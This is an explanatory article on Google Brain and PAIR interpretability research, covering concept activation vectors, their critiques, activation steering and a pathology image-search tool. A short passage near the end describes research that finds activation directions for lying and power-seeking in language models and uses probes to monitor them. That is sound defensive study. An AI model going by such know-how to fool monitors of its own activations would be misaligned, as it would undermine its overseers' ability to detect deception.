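# Interpretability research at Google Brain and PAIR in 2021 and 2022, and how it differed from safety-motivated work

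## Google's interpretability groups and the safety teams that formed beside them

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour or inner workings of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. In 2021 and 2022, Google was one of the main places where this research was done. Researchers in Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, and in People + AI Research (PAIR), a team that began inside Brain, worked on explanations for people who build neural networks, use them at work or are affected by their results. In the same two years, new teams, most visibly at the company Anthropic, took up interpretability because their members feared what advanced AI might do. They set out to reverse engineer language models, the networks that predict and write text. These teams shared many techniques and a few people with the Google groups.

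### Looking inside an image classifier

A neural network can sort photographs of animals into classes such as "zebra". It receives a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies a simple fixed function (a common one turns negative results into zero) and outputs the result, called its activation. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A training algorithm starts the weights at random and adjusts them, over many labelled photographs, until the right class usually gets the highest score. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network classified a particular photograph as "zebra".

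Much of the Google work relies on the idea that a direction in a layer's activation space can represent a concept. If a layer has 512 units, its activations on one photograph form a vector *h* of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is another such vector, *v*. If *v* has length one, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives *h · v*, which measures how far the photograph lies along the direction. If animals on grass generally lie further along *v* than animals on sand, then *v* represents something people have a word for, even if no single unit does. TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, finds a direction for a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes, and measures how often a small step along it raises the score for "zebra".

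The usual way to look for the grass direction is with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. A researcher labels some photographs "grass" or "no grass", leaves the network unchanged, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h + b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the probe also sorts new photographs correctly, the layer carries information about grass that a linear model can extract, and *w* gives the direction. This doesn't show that the information affects the zebra score.

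A probe's success also doesn't show that training put the information there, unless the result is compared with one from untrained representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability for language models, recall that many early probes seemed to extract more from random word vectors than from trained ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of result to a well-known 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain activity, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests it ran. Probes and several other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

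Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to a single prediction. For an image classifier that recognizes zebras, the simplest version computes how much the zebra score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. This is the partial derivative ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *s* is the zebra score and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*. A saliency map displays the sizes of these derivatives as an image, with larger values brighter. Bright pixels on the animal's flank look reassuring, but bright pixels on the grass suggest that the classifier relies on a spurious correlation. Most zebras in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass predicts the label there, but the classifier may fail on a zebra in a car park. For a language model, the method scores words instead of pixels.

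But a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. Where the score has levelled off, brightening one pixel may barely change it, so a pixel that mattered a great deal can get a value near zero. Researchers proposed many fixes, and then had to ask whether the corrected maps described the network at all.

### PAIR and Been Kim's research

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, both senior staff research scientists at Google Brain, announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. They came to machine learning from data visualisation. According to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, they met at IBM and founded a start-up together before Google hired them, and they co-founded PAIR with Jess Holbrook, who studied user experience. 9to5Google reported that the team had 12 full-time staff at its launch.

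Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) wrote in *PAIR*, the group's announcement, that its purpose was to "study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems". They named three audiences. Engineers and researchers needed practical tools and teaching materials to build and understand machine-learning systems. Experts in other fields, such as doctors, technicians, designers, farmers and musicians, might need support as AI entered their work. For everyday users, the question was how to make the technology inclusive. Interpretability served all three aims but was only part of the program, and the announcement does not discuss AI escaping human control. The first products, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, showed engineers their training data rather than their models, on the argument that machine learning requires debugging the data as well as the code.

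Viégas later gave an example of what an explanation meant in this setting. Google Flights alerted users to the right time to buy a ticket, but users wondered why they should trust the alert. The designers, working from a PAIR guidebook, added a graph of the fare over the past few months. This gave travellers evidence they could judge, and it didn't require examining the inside of a neural network. Viégas reported that people responded very well to the graph.

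Been Kim pursued her own research programme at Google Brain. Her 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT was on interactive and interpretable models, and Google Research's *Been Kim* describes two lines of work: methods for explaining existing models, and models that are interpretable by construction. Kim wants people to communicate with complex models through "higher-level, human-friendly concepts", so that the result makes sense to everyone, however little they know about machine learning. This aim is close to PAIR's mission, but she developed more methods and fewer products than PAIR did. A large share of her papers test whether explanation methods work, including popular ones from her own field.

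The two programmes shared many authors. Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg were co-authors on SmoothGrad (2017), which cleans up a saliency map by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of a picture; TCAV (2018); and a 2019 study of the geometry of BERT, a Google language model. All three also worked on a 2019 image-search tool for doctors with Michael Terry, who later co-led PAIR. In 2021 Kim and Wattenberg published a study of whether neural networks complete broken shapes as people do. Kim also worked on a 2022 paper about spurious correlations with Hal Abelson of MIT, one of two visiting academics named in PAIR's 2017 announcement.

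Still, the two did some of their work separately. Kim wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the best-known of her critical papers, with collaborators who did not include PAIR's founders. Both founders worked on *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) without her. Her work on the chess program AlphaZero was largely a collaboration with DeepMind, then a separate AI laboratory within Alphabet.

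### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

PAIR (People + AI Research) began in Brain and later moved to Google's Responsible AI organisation, where Meredith Ringel Morris directed it for a time, according to Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris*. By May 2023 Terry and Lucas Dixon led it. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, placed it in the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team, inside Google Research. They wanted AI to be "more understandable, interpretable, fun, and usable by more people", a stated mission that had hardly changed since 2017.

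In April 2023, Google took Brain out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), published on 20 April, described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind*, the chief executives of Google and DeepMind, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, told employees that Google DeepMind would build the most capable systems, while Google Research would keep several fields, including responsible AI. The merger thus put Kim's old team and PAIR in different organisations.

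The separation lasted about a year. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people who build the models. He did not name PAIR, but by mid-2025 Ian Tenney, who helped create PAIR's tool for inspecting language models, listed his affiliation on his homepage as the PAIR team at Google DeepMind.

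PAIR and Kim were both still active in 2026. In *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab*, Bhatia (2026) interviewed Crystal Qian, a senior research scientist at PAIR who studies how language models affect groups of people as they deliberate. Dixon, who previously co-led PAIR, is now a research director at Google DeepMind, according to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*. Kim is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. In April 2026 she spoke at three workshops of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a paper at the main conference on teaching language models new words (Google Research, *Google at ICLR 2026*, 2026). Wattenberg listed Harvard as his affiliation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey he wrote with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several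 safety organisations.

### Chris Olah, Anthropic and the meaning of "safety-motivated"

Safety-motivated interpretability also traces back to Google Brain, where Chris Olah worked until 2018. He and his colleagues there produced pictures of what individual units in image classifiers respond to. He then moved to OpenAI, where he and others published the Circuits thread, a series of articles, from March 2020 to April 2021. A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the zebra classifier, units that respond to black-and-white edges might feed a unit that responds to stripes, and a researcher would try to show from the weights how the stripe unit is built from the edge units.

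Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of reverse engineering. He wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability for images and had begun to attract serious doubts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is one of the papers they cite for those doubts, so Kim's criticism is part of the background to mechanistic interpretability as well as to Google's own programme.

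Olah and others from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Its interpretability team turned from images to language, and that December it published the first of its papers on circuits in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, and DeepMind had smaller efforts in these years. Many newcomers to the area came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs and forums and at invitation-only workshops, where many established researchers never saw them.

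"Safety-motivated" here describes research meant chiefly to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI that people cannot control. Making a particular product safe to use is a different aim. Google's researchers worked on this ordinary kind of safety throughout this period, on problems like helping a doctor know when a diagnostic model is wrong.

The definition is based on motive because method is a poor guide. "Mechanistic" is now used so loosely that, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's count, two of its four current uses refer to a research community rather than a technique. The safety teams have also changed their techniques while keeping the same aim. In December 2025 Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems on the path to safe advanced AI.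 Anthropic's team has made a similar turn towards work likely to help safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

"Non-safety" is an awkward label for the Google researchers if it describes why they did the work, since people can have more than one motive. Kim co-authored *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) with Paul Christiano and other prominent figures in AI safety. In December 2025 she spoke at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability whose organisers included both Wattenberg and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's mechanistic team, according to Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). But both examples date from after 2022, and by then concern about advanced AI had spread well beyond the groups that started with it. Whether the label fits the work of 2021 and 2022 depends on each project's purpose and on what its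 researchers wrote about it at the time.

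## How concept activation vectors work and what they showed

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, was the method Google's interpretability researchers carried into 2021. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. In 2019, according to Kim's homepage, Sundar Pichai presented TCAV in his keynote at Google's I/O developer conference as a tool for building AI for everyone.

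The paper raises two objections to saliency maps. Each map covers one picture, so someone who wants to know how a classifier recognizes cats in general has to look at many maps and form an impression. The viewer also can't choose which concepts a map picks up. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the viewer still can't tell how much ears matter to the class "cat".

Kim and colleagues set four goals for an alternative. "Accessibility" meant users would need little or no expertise in machine learning. "Customization" meant they could test any concept, including one nobody had considered during training. "Plug-in readiness" meant the method would work on an existing model without retraining or changing it. "Global quantification" meant a single number would describe a whole class of inputs.

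### From example photographs to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst first collects photographs of striped things, which need not come from the training data. A few dozen can be enough. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst also collects random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.

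Next, the analyst trains a linear probe to tell the striped photographs from the random ones. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the unit vector *v* perpendicular to this surface that points to the striped side.

TCAV then adds what a probe alone lacks, a test of whether the zebra score depends on this direction. Let *h* be the activations on one zebra photograph, and let *s*(*h*) be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The photograph's sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

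*S* = lim (ε → 0) [*s*(*h* + ε*v*) − *s*(*h*)] / ε = ∇*s*(*h*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*s*(*h*) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation increases. Its dot product with *v* is *S*, the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards "striped". A simple saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but for one pixel at a time. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is above zero.

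Suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has five zebra photographs. For the first photograph, the gradient is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a second CAV, (0.28, 0.96), about 20 degrees from the first.

| Photograph | Gradient | *S* with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | *S* with CAV (0.28, 0.96) |
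|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the first CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their size. If the third photograph's gradient were ten times as large, its sensitivity would be −2.0 and the average over the five photographs would drop from 0.34 to −0.02. On average, a step towards "striped" would then barely change the zebra score, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes size into account, but they preferred the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret.

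The second CAV shows what might happen if the analyst drew a different set of random photographs. The probe would learn a slightly different boundary, three of the five sensitivities would change sign, and the score would fall to 0.6. A more basic problem is that the procedure always returns a vector, even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Because zebra photographs tend to resemble one another, their gradients may point in similar directions, so a meaningless vector could score 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next.

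For this reason, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction, and discarded concepts that failed. At one layer of a standard classifier, for example, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. With so many runs, though, even a small departure from 0.5 can pass, so the test shows that an effect is stable but not that it is large.

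In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how much the random photographs matter. They proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off, no matter how many examples they added. They attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, like photograph 2 in the table, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. They suggest dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, which supports the original practice of repeating the test.

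### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues first checked that the CAVs matched their labels. They sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. Sorting pictures this way can therefore reveal associations in the examples used to define a CAV. Google researchers later used the same method in an image-search tool for doctors.

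They then tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were reassuring. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results were less welcome. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had classes for gender or race. For "dumbbell", the most important of the concepts tested was "arms". Earlier images, optimized to excite the network, had also shown a dumbbell with an arm holding it. TCAV made it possible to measure associations that people had previously suspected from looking at examples.

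A concept's effect also varied by layer. Texture concepts such as stripes influenced the zebra score from early layers on, while the racial concept had a stronger effect closer to the output. The linear probes recognized simple concepts like colour throughout the network, but they recognized objects and people better in later layers. This fitted the usual view that a network builds complex features out of simple ones.

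Kim and colleagues could not check any of these results against a known right answer, so they built a test that had one. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network was relying mainly on the picture.

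For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption and some on the picture, and the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed this pattern closely. This match is the paper's best evidence that the score reflects what a network does, although the test covers only a few classes and a very obvious shortcut.

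Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps for two of these networks to 50 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person looked at four photographs at a time with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study shows that people understood these maps poorly, but it didn't test how well they would understand TCAV scores.

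In the experiment closest to the intended use, Kim and colleagues examined a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors assign a grade by looking for particular signs, and the researchers made a CAV for each sign.

At level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored high. The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, so the score suggested a reason for an error already visible in the results. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. TCAV had no way to do that, and the researchers did not test whether it would have fixed the error. But the doctor could discuss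 the model in her own vocabulary, which was the paper's aim.

### Finding concepts automatically and building them in

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of, and Kim and colleagues suggested that future methods might find concepts automatically. Been Kim worked on several such methods. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), known as ACE, discovers concepts that explain a prediction, without anyone having to collect examples of each one. A 2020 method looks for a set of concepts sufficient to explain a model's predictions. DISSECT (2022) learns concepts and generates series of images that show more or less of each. For concept bottleneck models (2020), Kim and her co-authors instead built the concepts into the model, where people can control their influence. The designer has to choose the concepts before training, so these models lack plug-in readiness. The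 TCAV paper also suggested that people might learn from the concepts of a superhuman network, an idea Kim later pursued with AlphaZero.

### Criticisms of TCAV

Kim co-wrote one of the earliest criticisms of TCAV. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) argued that TCAV scores could reflect correlation rather than causation. The team drew pictures of a single horizontal or vertical bar and trained a network to tell the two apart. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to classify by orientation alone, and recolouring a bar did not change the classification. TCAV still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

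They proposed to measure the causal effect directly. For a concept *C* and a classifier whose output for an image *I* is *f*(*I*), the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept to present or absent while leaving everything else unchanged. This is easy with computer-drawn bars, but nobody can remove a car from a street photograph by changing one setting. For harder cases, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept.

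In one test they pasted an object into 60% of a set of bathroom pictures and 40% of a set of shower pictures, then trained a network to distinguish the two rooms. The object's true effect on the output was 0.13. The better of their two estimates was 0.154, while the TCAV score was 0.723. Their other estimate, which starts from a real image and changes it, was sometimes far off. In a bar experiment where the true effect was 0.39, it was 0.04. The generative model also learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it may add a car when it is meant to add a bicycle.

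The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TCAV, because CaCE measures how much the output changes, while the TCAV score is the fraction of examples on which the concept's effect is positive. A concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can therefore score 1.0 on TCAV and close to zero on CaCE. TCAV is also not purely a measure of correlation, since its derivative describes how a change in the activations would affect the output. The correlation enters mainly through the CAV. If most of the green examples are also vertical, the direction labelled "green" may partly represent "vertical", which the network does depend on. The objection is still serious for anyone auditing a model, because a high score for "female" on the class "apron" does not show that the output would change if a man wore the apron.

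The choice of examples can change a CAV even without such a planted correlation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton made two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in the same scene-classification network, one from each of two labelled image datasets. Each vector recognized its concept fairly well in its own dataset, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.08 and was slightly negative for "rock".

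Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that the two vectors had low similarity because the datasets differed. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. The low similarity means that analysts can't assume a CAV is the only direction for a concept, though it doesn't prove that the two vectors would give different TCAV scores, because many different boundaries can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers recommend using concept examples that resemble the model's training data. They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network uses those concepts to recognize the classes.

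They also tested concept-based explanations on 125 people. Participants given explanations that used eight concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those shown example images, but answers varied so widely that the difference means little. As the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, the share of concepts that people could identify in a picture fell from 71.7% to 56.8%. These explanations were longer than TCAV's single score, but the result gives reason to doubt their shared assumption that people will find concepts easy to use.

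In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested CAVs on simple synthetic images in which they controlled how concepts and classes were related, and found three more specific faults. CAVs for the same concept in different layers can have different effects on the output. A CAV may mix several concepts, such as "striped" and "red". It may also depend on position, representing, for example, stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes anywhere. In a skin-cancer classifier, mixed concepts made the TCAV results uninterpretable, and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a CAV meant.

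Nicolson and colleagues still recommend the method, but with three checks, which are to make CAVs for several layers, compare the vectors of related concepts, and map where in the picture each vector responds. They also found a use for one of the faults. By making separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, a researcher can test whether a network treats stripes the same way wherever they appear. Their review of earlier studies lists many that would have benefited from such checks, including the AlphaZero work.

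Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that someone could deliberately make an important concept appear unimportant in TCAV's results, or the reverse, by subtly changing the concept images. This matters most when an auditor relies on examples supplied by someone else.

Finally, a CAV assumes that a single direction can represent a concept. If striped photographs formed two separate clusters with other photographs between them, no flat boundary would separate them well. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) replaces the vector with a region that can have curved boundaries. Its explanations agreed better with human annotations than those from CAVs, but regions require more computation. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the computation for a region grows with the square of the number of random examples, while for a CAV it grows in direct proportion.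 Experience with language models has since suggested that single directions are good enough for a surprising range of concepts.

### Concept directions in language models

TCAV calculates how a score would change after an infinitely small step along a concept direction. Researchers can also take a real step, which they call activation steering. If *h* is a vector of activations in a language model and *v* is a direction for honesty, they can replace *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model writes, where α sets the size of the step. They can also monitor how strongly the concept is present by computing *h* · *v* as the model runs, without changing the activations. Both uses became popular in 2023 among people concerned about the safety of advanced AI.

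Viégas and Wattenberg, who had both worked on TCAV, later worked at Harvard with Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) on *Inference-Time Intervention*, a study of how to make language models more truthful. The group used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head, a component that passes information between words, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then shifted the activations of selected heads in the truthful direction as the model answered.

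Steering raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on Alpaca, a small open model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Steering too strongly made the model safe but useless, because it increasingly answered "I have no comment". On a related model, the score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction. Steering along the perpendicular to the probe's boundary, which is how TCAV defines a CAV, raised it to 34.8%. A simpler direction, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, raised it to 42.3%.

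Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this difference of averages for making stable CAVs, because it varied least for a given amount of computing. Many steering methods are also based on it. Evidently, the direction that best separates two sets of examples is not always the best one for changing a model's behaviour.

The clearest safety-motivated example is *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), led from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They looked for directions that represent concepts such as truth and emotion, and processes such as lying and seeking power. To find a direction, they gave a model many short texts, asked it how much of the concept each contained, recorded its activations and fitted a linear model to those activations. They could then use the direction to detect whether the model was lying, or to change its behaviour.

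By default, Zou and colleagues did not label their examples because they wanted to avoid human bias, which they considered important for extracting concepts from systems that surpass people. TCAV, by contrast, starts with a person who already has a concept in mind. The group also contrasted their "top-down" approach with the study of circuits, arguing that their approach could already make progress on many of the safety problems that mechanistic interpretability researchers hoped to solve in the long run.

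Whether such work descends from TCAV is open to interpretation. Wenkmann and Garreau describe steering as a further use of CAVs and cite *Representation Engineering* as an example. The papers themselves suggest a looser connection. Zou and colleagues cite TCAV once, in a list of earlier work on directions for concepts. They compare their method more closely with activation addition, a 2023 technique that subtracts a model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from those on another, such as "Love". *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an account of steering, likewise traces it from activation addition to methods that average over many pairs of examples.

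Li and colleagues do not cite TCAV, even though two of them, Viégas and Wattenberg, had helped to invent it. They trace the idea of altering activations to a 2019 method for controlling generated text, and use linear probes as a standard tool. The TCAV paper had drawn on Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on linear probes and on older research showing meaningful directions among word vectors, which the steering papers also cite. Citations are an imperfect record of influence, and Viégas and Wattenberg obviously knew their own method. Still, the evidence suggests that researchers developed steering largely independently of TCAV, from ideas that TCAV had already used.

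Later methods have gone further towards some of TCAV's goals. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a recipe in which a person defines a concept and a language model writes the examples. Five pairs of contrasting prompts, each combined with 100 questions, give 500 activation differences to average at each layer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tests its directions both for steering and on 11 monitoring tasks. But reliability is still a problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

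In 2025, work by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team unexpectedly supported the use of simple directions. The team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches a concept the model uses. As with ACE, people don't have to choose the concepts in advance. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes on the practical task of detecting when a user's request to a language model had a harmful purpose. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including requests that looked harmful but weren't.

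The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single direction from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still found the autoencoders helpful for spotting spurious correlations in their own dataset, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. They removed these correlations before the comparison, which may have helped the probes.

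Other tests were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, including in identifying spurious correlations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features.

Interpretability researcher Sam Marks, discussing the DeepMind results online, doubted that they revealed much about sparse autoencoders in particular. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than a probe trained directly for the job. He also objected to counting the probe as a success for interpretability, because it is an ordinary classifier if researchers only classify inputs with it and never use the direction it finds. TCAV meets his condition because it uses the direction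 to calculate how a concept affects the model's output.

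## Explanations designed around doctors, designers and other users

The doctor who helped Kim and colleagues test TCAV on an eye-disease model wanted to give one sign less weight, but TCAV had no control for doing so. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google researchers gave doctors such a control, though in an image-search tool rather than a diagnostic model. They turned concept activation vectors into sliders that a pathologist could drag.

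The term "human-centered" was widely used outside Google. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021), who worked at Microsoft and IBM, called explainability "an inherently human-centric property". In practice, a human-centered approach meant starting with what a particular person was trying to do, then working out what that person needed to know about the model or be able to change.

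### A search tool for pathologists

Pathologists diagnose prostate cancer by looking at tissue under a microscope and assigning a Gleason grade, which indicates how severe the cancer is likely to be. The grade usually determines the treatment, but tissue of different grades can look alike. When pathologists are unsure, they look for similar images in textbooks or online, ask an expert or order more tests. The Google tool, SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), let them search images from patients already diagnosed.

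SMILY uses a general-purpose image network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers like the activation vectors described earlier. Similar pictures get embeddings that lie close together, so the tool returns the nearest neighbours of the pathologist's image, about 15 to a page. But pictures with similar embeddings aren't always similar in the ways a doctor cares about. In design sessions over several months, three pathologists told the team that they wanted to choose which features counted. A pathologist might care about inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it the next.

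If the important feature is in one place, such as a single gland, the pathologist can crop the image around it, and SMILY compares the crop with others of similar size. Cropping doesn't work for a pattern that runs through the whole image. The pathologist can instead pin search results that show the pattern well, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches around the average. But the pinned images may share irrelevant features, and the search will favour those too.

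The sliders deal with concepts that are hard to crop or that don't appear in any of the results. Two pathologists marked which concepts they saw in 100 images, and the team fitted a CAV for each concept. If *q* is the embedding of the pathologist's image and *v* is the CAV for fused glands, the slider replaces *q* with

*q*′ = *q* + α*v*

where α is the slider's setting. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *q* at (0.2, 0.5) and *v* equal to (0.6, 0.8). Moving the slider to +0.5 would shift the search to (0.5, 0.9), and SMILY would show the images nearest to that point. There is no class score and no derivative, as there would be in TCAV. The sum is the same one used in activation steering, but here the new vector goes to a search index and not back into the network.

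About 20 labelled images were enough for a usable slider. CAVs trained on that many had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with CAVs trained on all the labels. Users who moved the slider away from "fused glands" expected to see separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The team fixed this by using images of the opposite concept as the negative examples.

Cai and colleagues then checked that the controls worked as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly a wanted feature appeared in the results, from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Cropping raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, pinning examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and the sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. The slider results showed more of the concept in 99% of cases. Another pathologist saw the images without the concept names and guessed most of the names correctly. But for fused glands, this pathologist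 also named three other concepts, two of them biologically related to fused glands, so that CAV did not isolate the concept.

### What the pathologists thought of it

In the main user study, 12 pathologists, with about ten years' experience on average, each assessed six prostate images. They used SMILY for three images and, for the other three, a conventional interface that only listed results by similarity. The team chose images that pathologists had previously disagreed about. Some lay on the border between two grades, some had a large but irrelevant feature, and some mixed several patterns.

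| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Conventional interface | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Images were useful for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort needed | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Helped in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| System is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| System is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would continue using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 participants preferred SMILY. Frustration did not differ. The capability and benevolence ratings come from a standard account of trust, in which benevolence is the belief that the trusted party wants to do you good. The largest gap was in benevolence. Cai and colleagues suggest that SMILY seemed benevolent because it adapted to what users cared about.

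The study compared a full set of controls with none, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concept sliders. The activity logs give some indication, as each round of refining by concept took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for refining by example. Participants also asked for more concepts. Several found the fused-glands slider particularly helpful for borderline cases, because they could see where their own case fell in a range of images from separate to fused.

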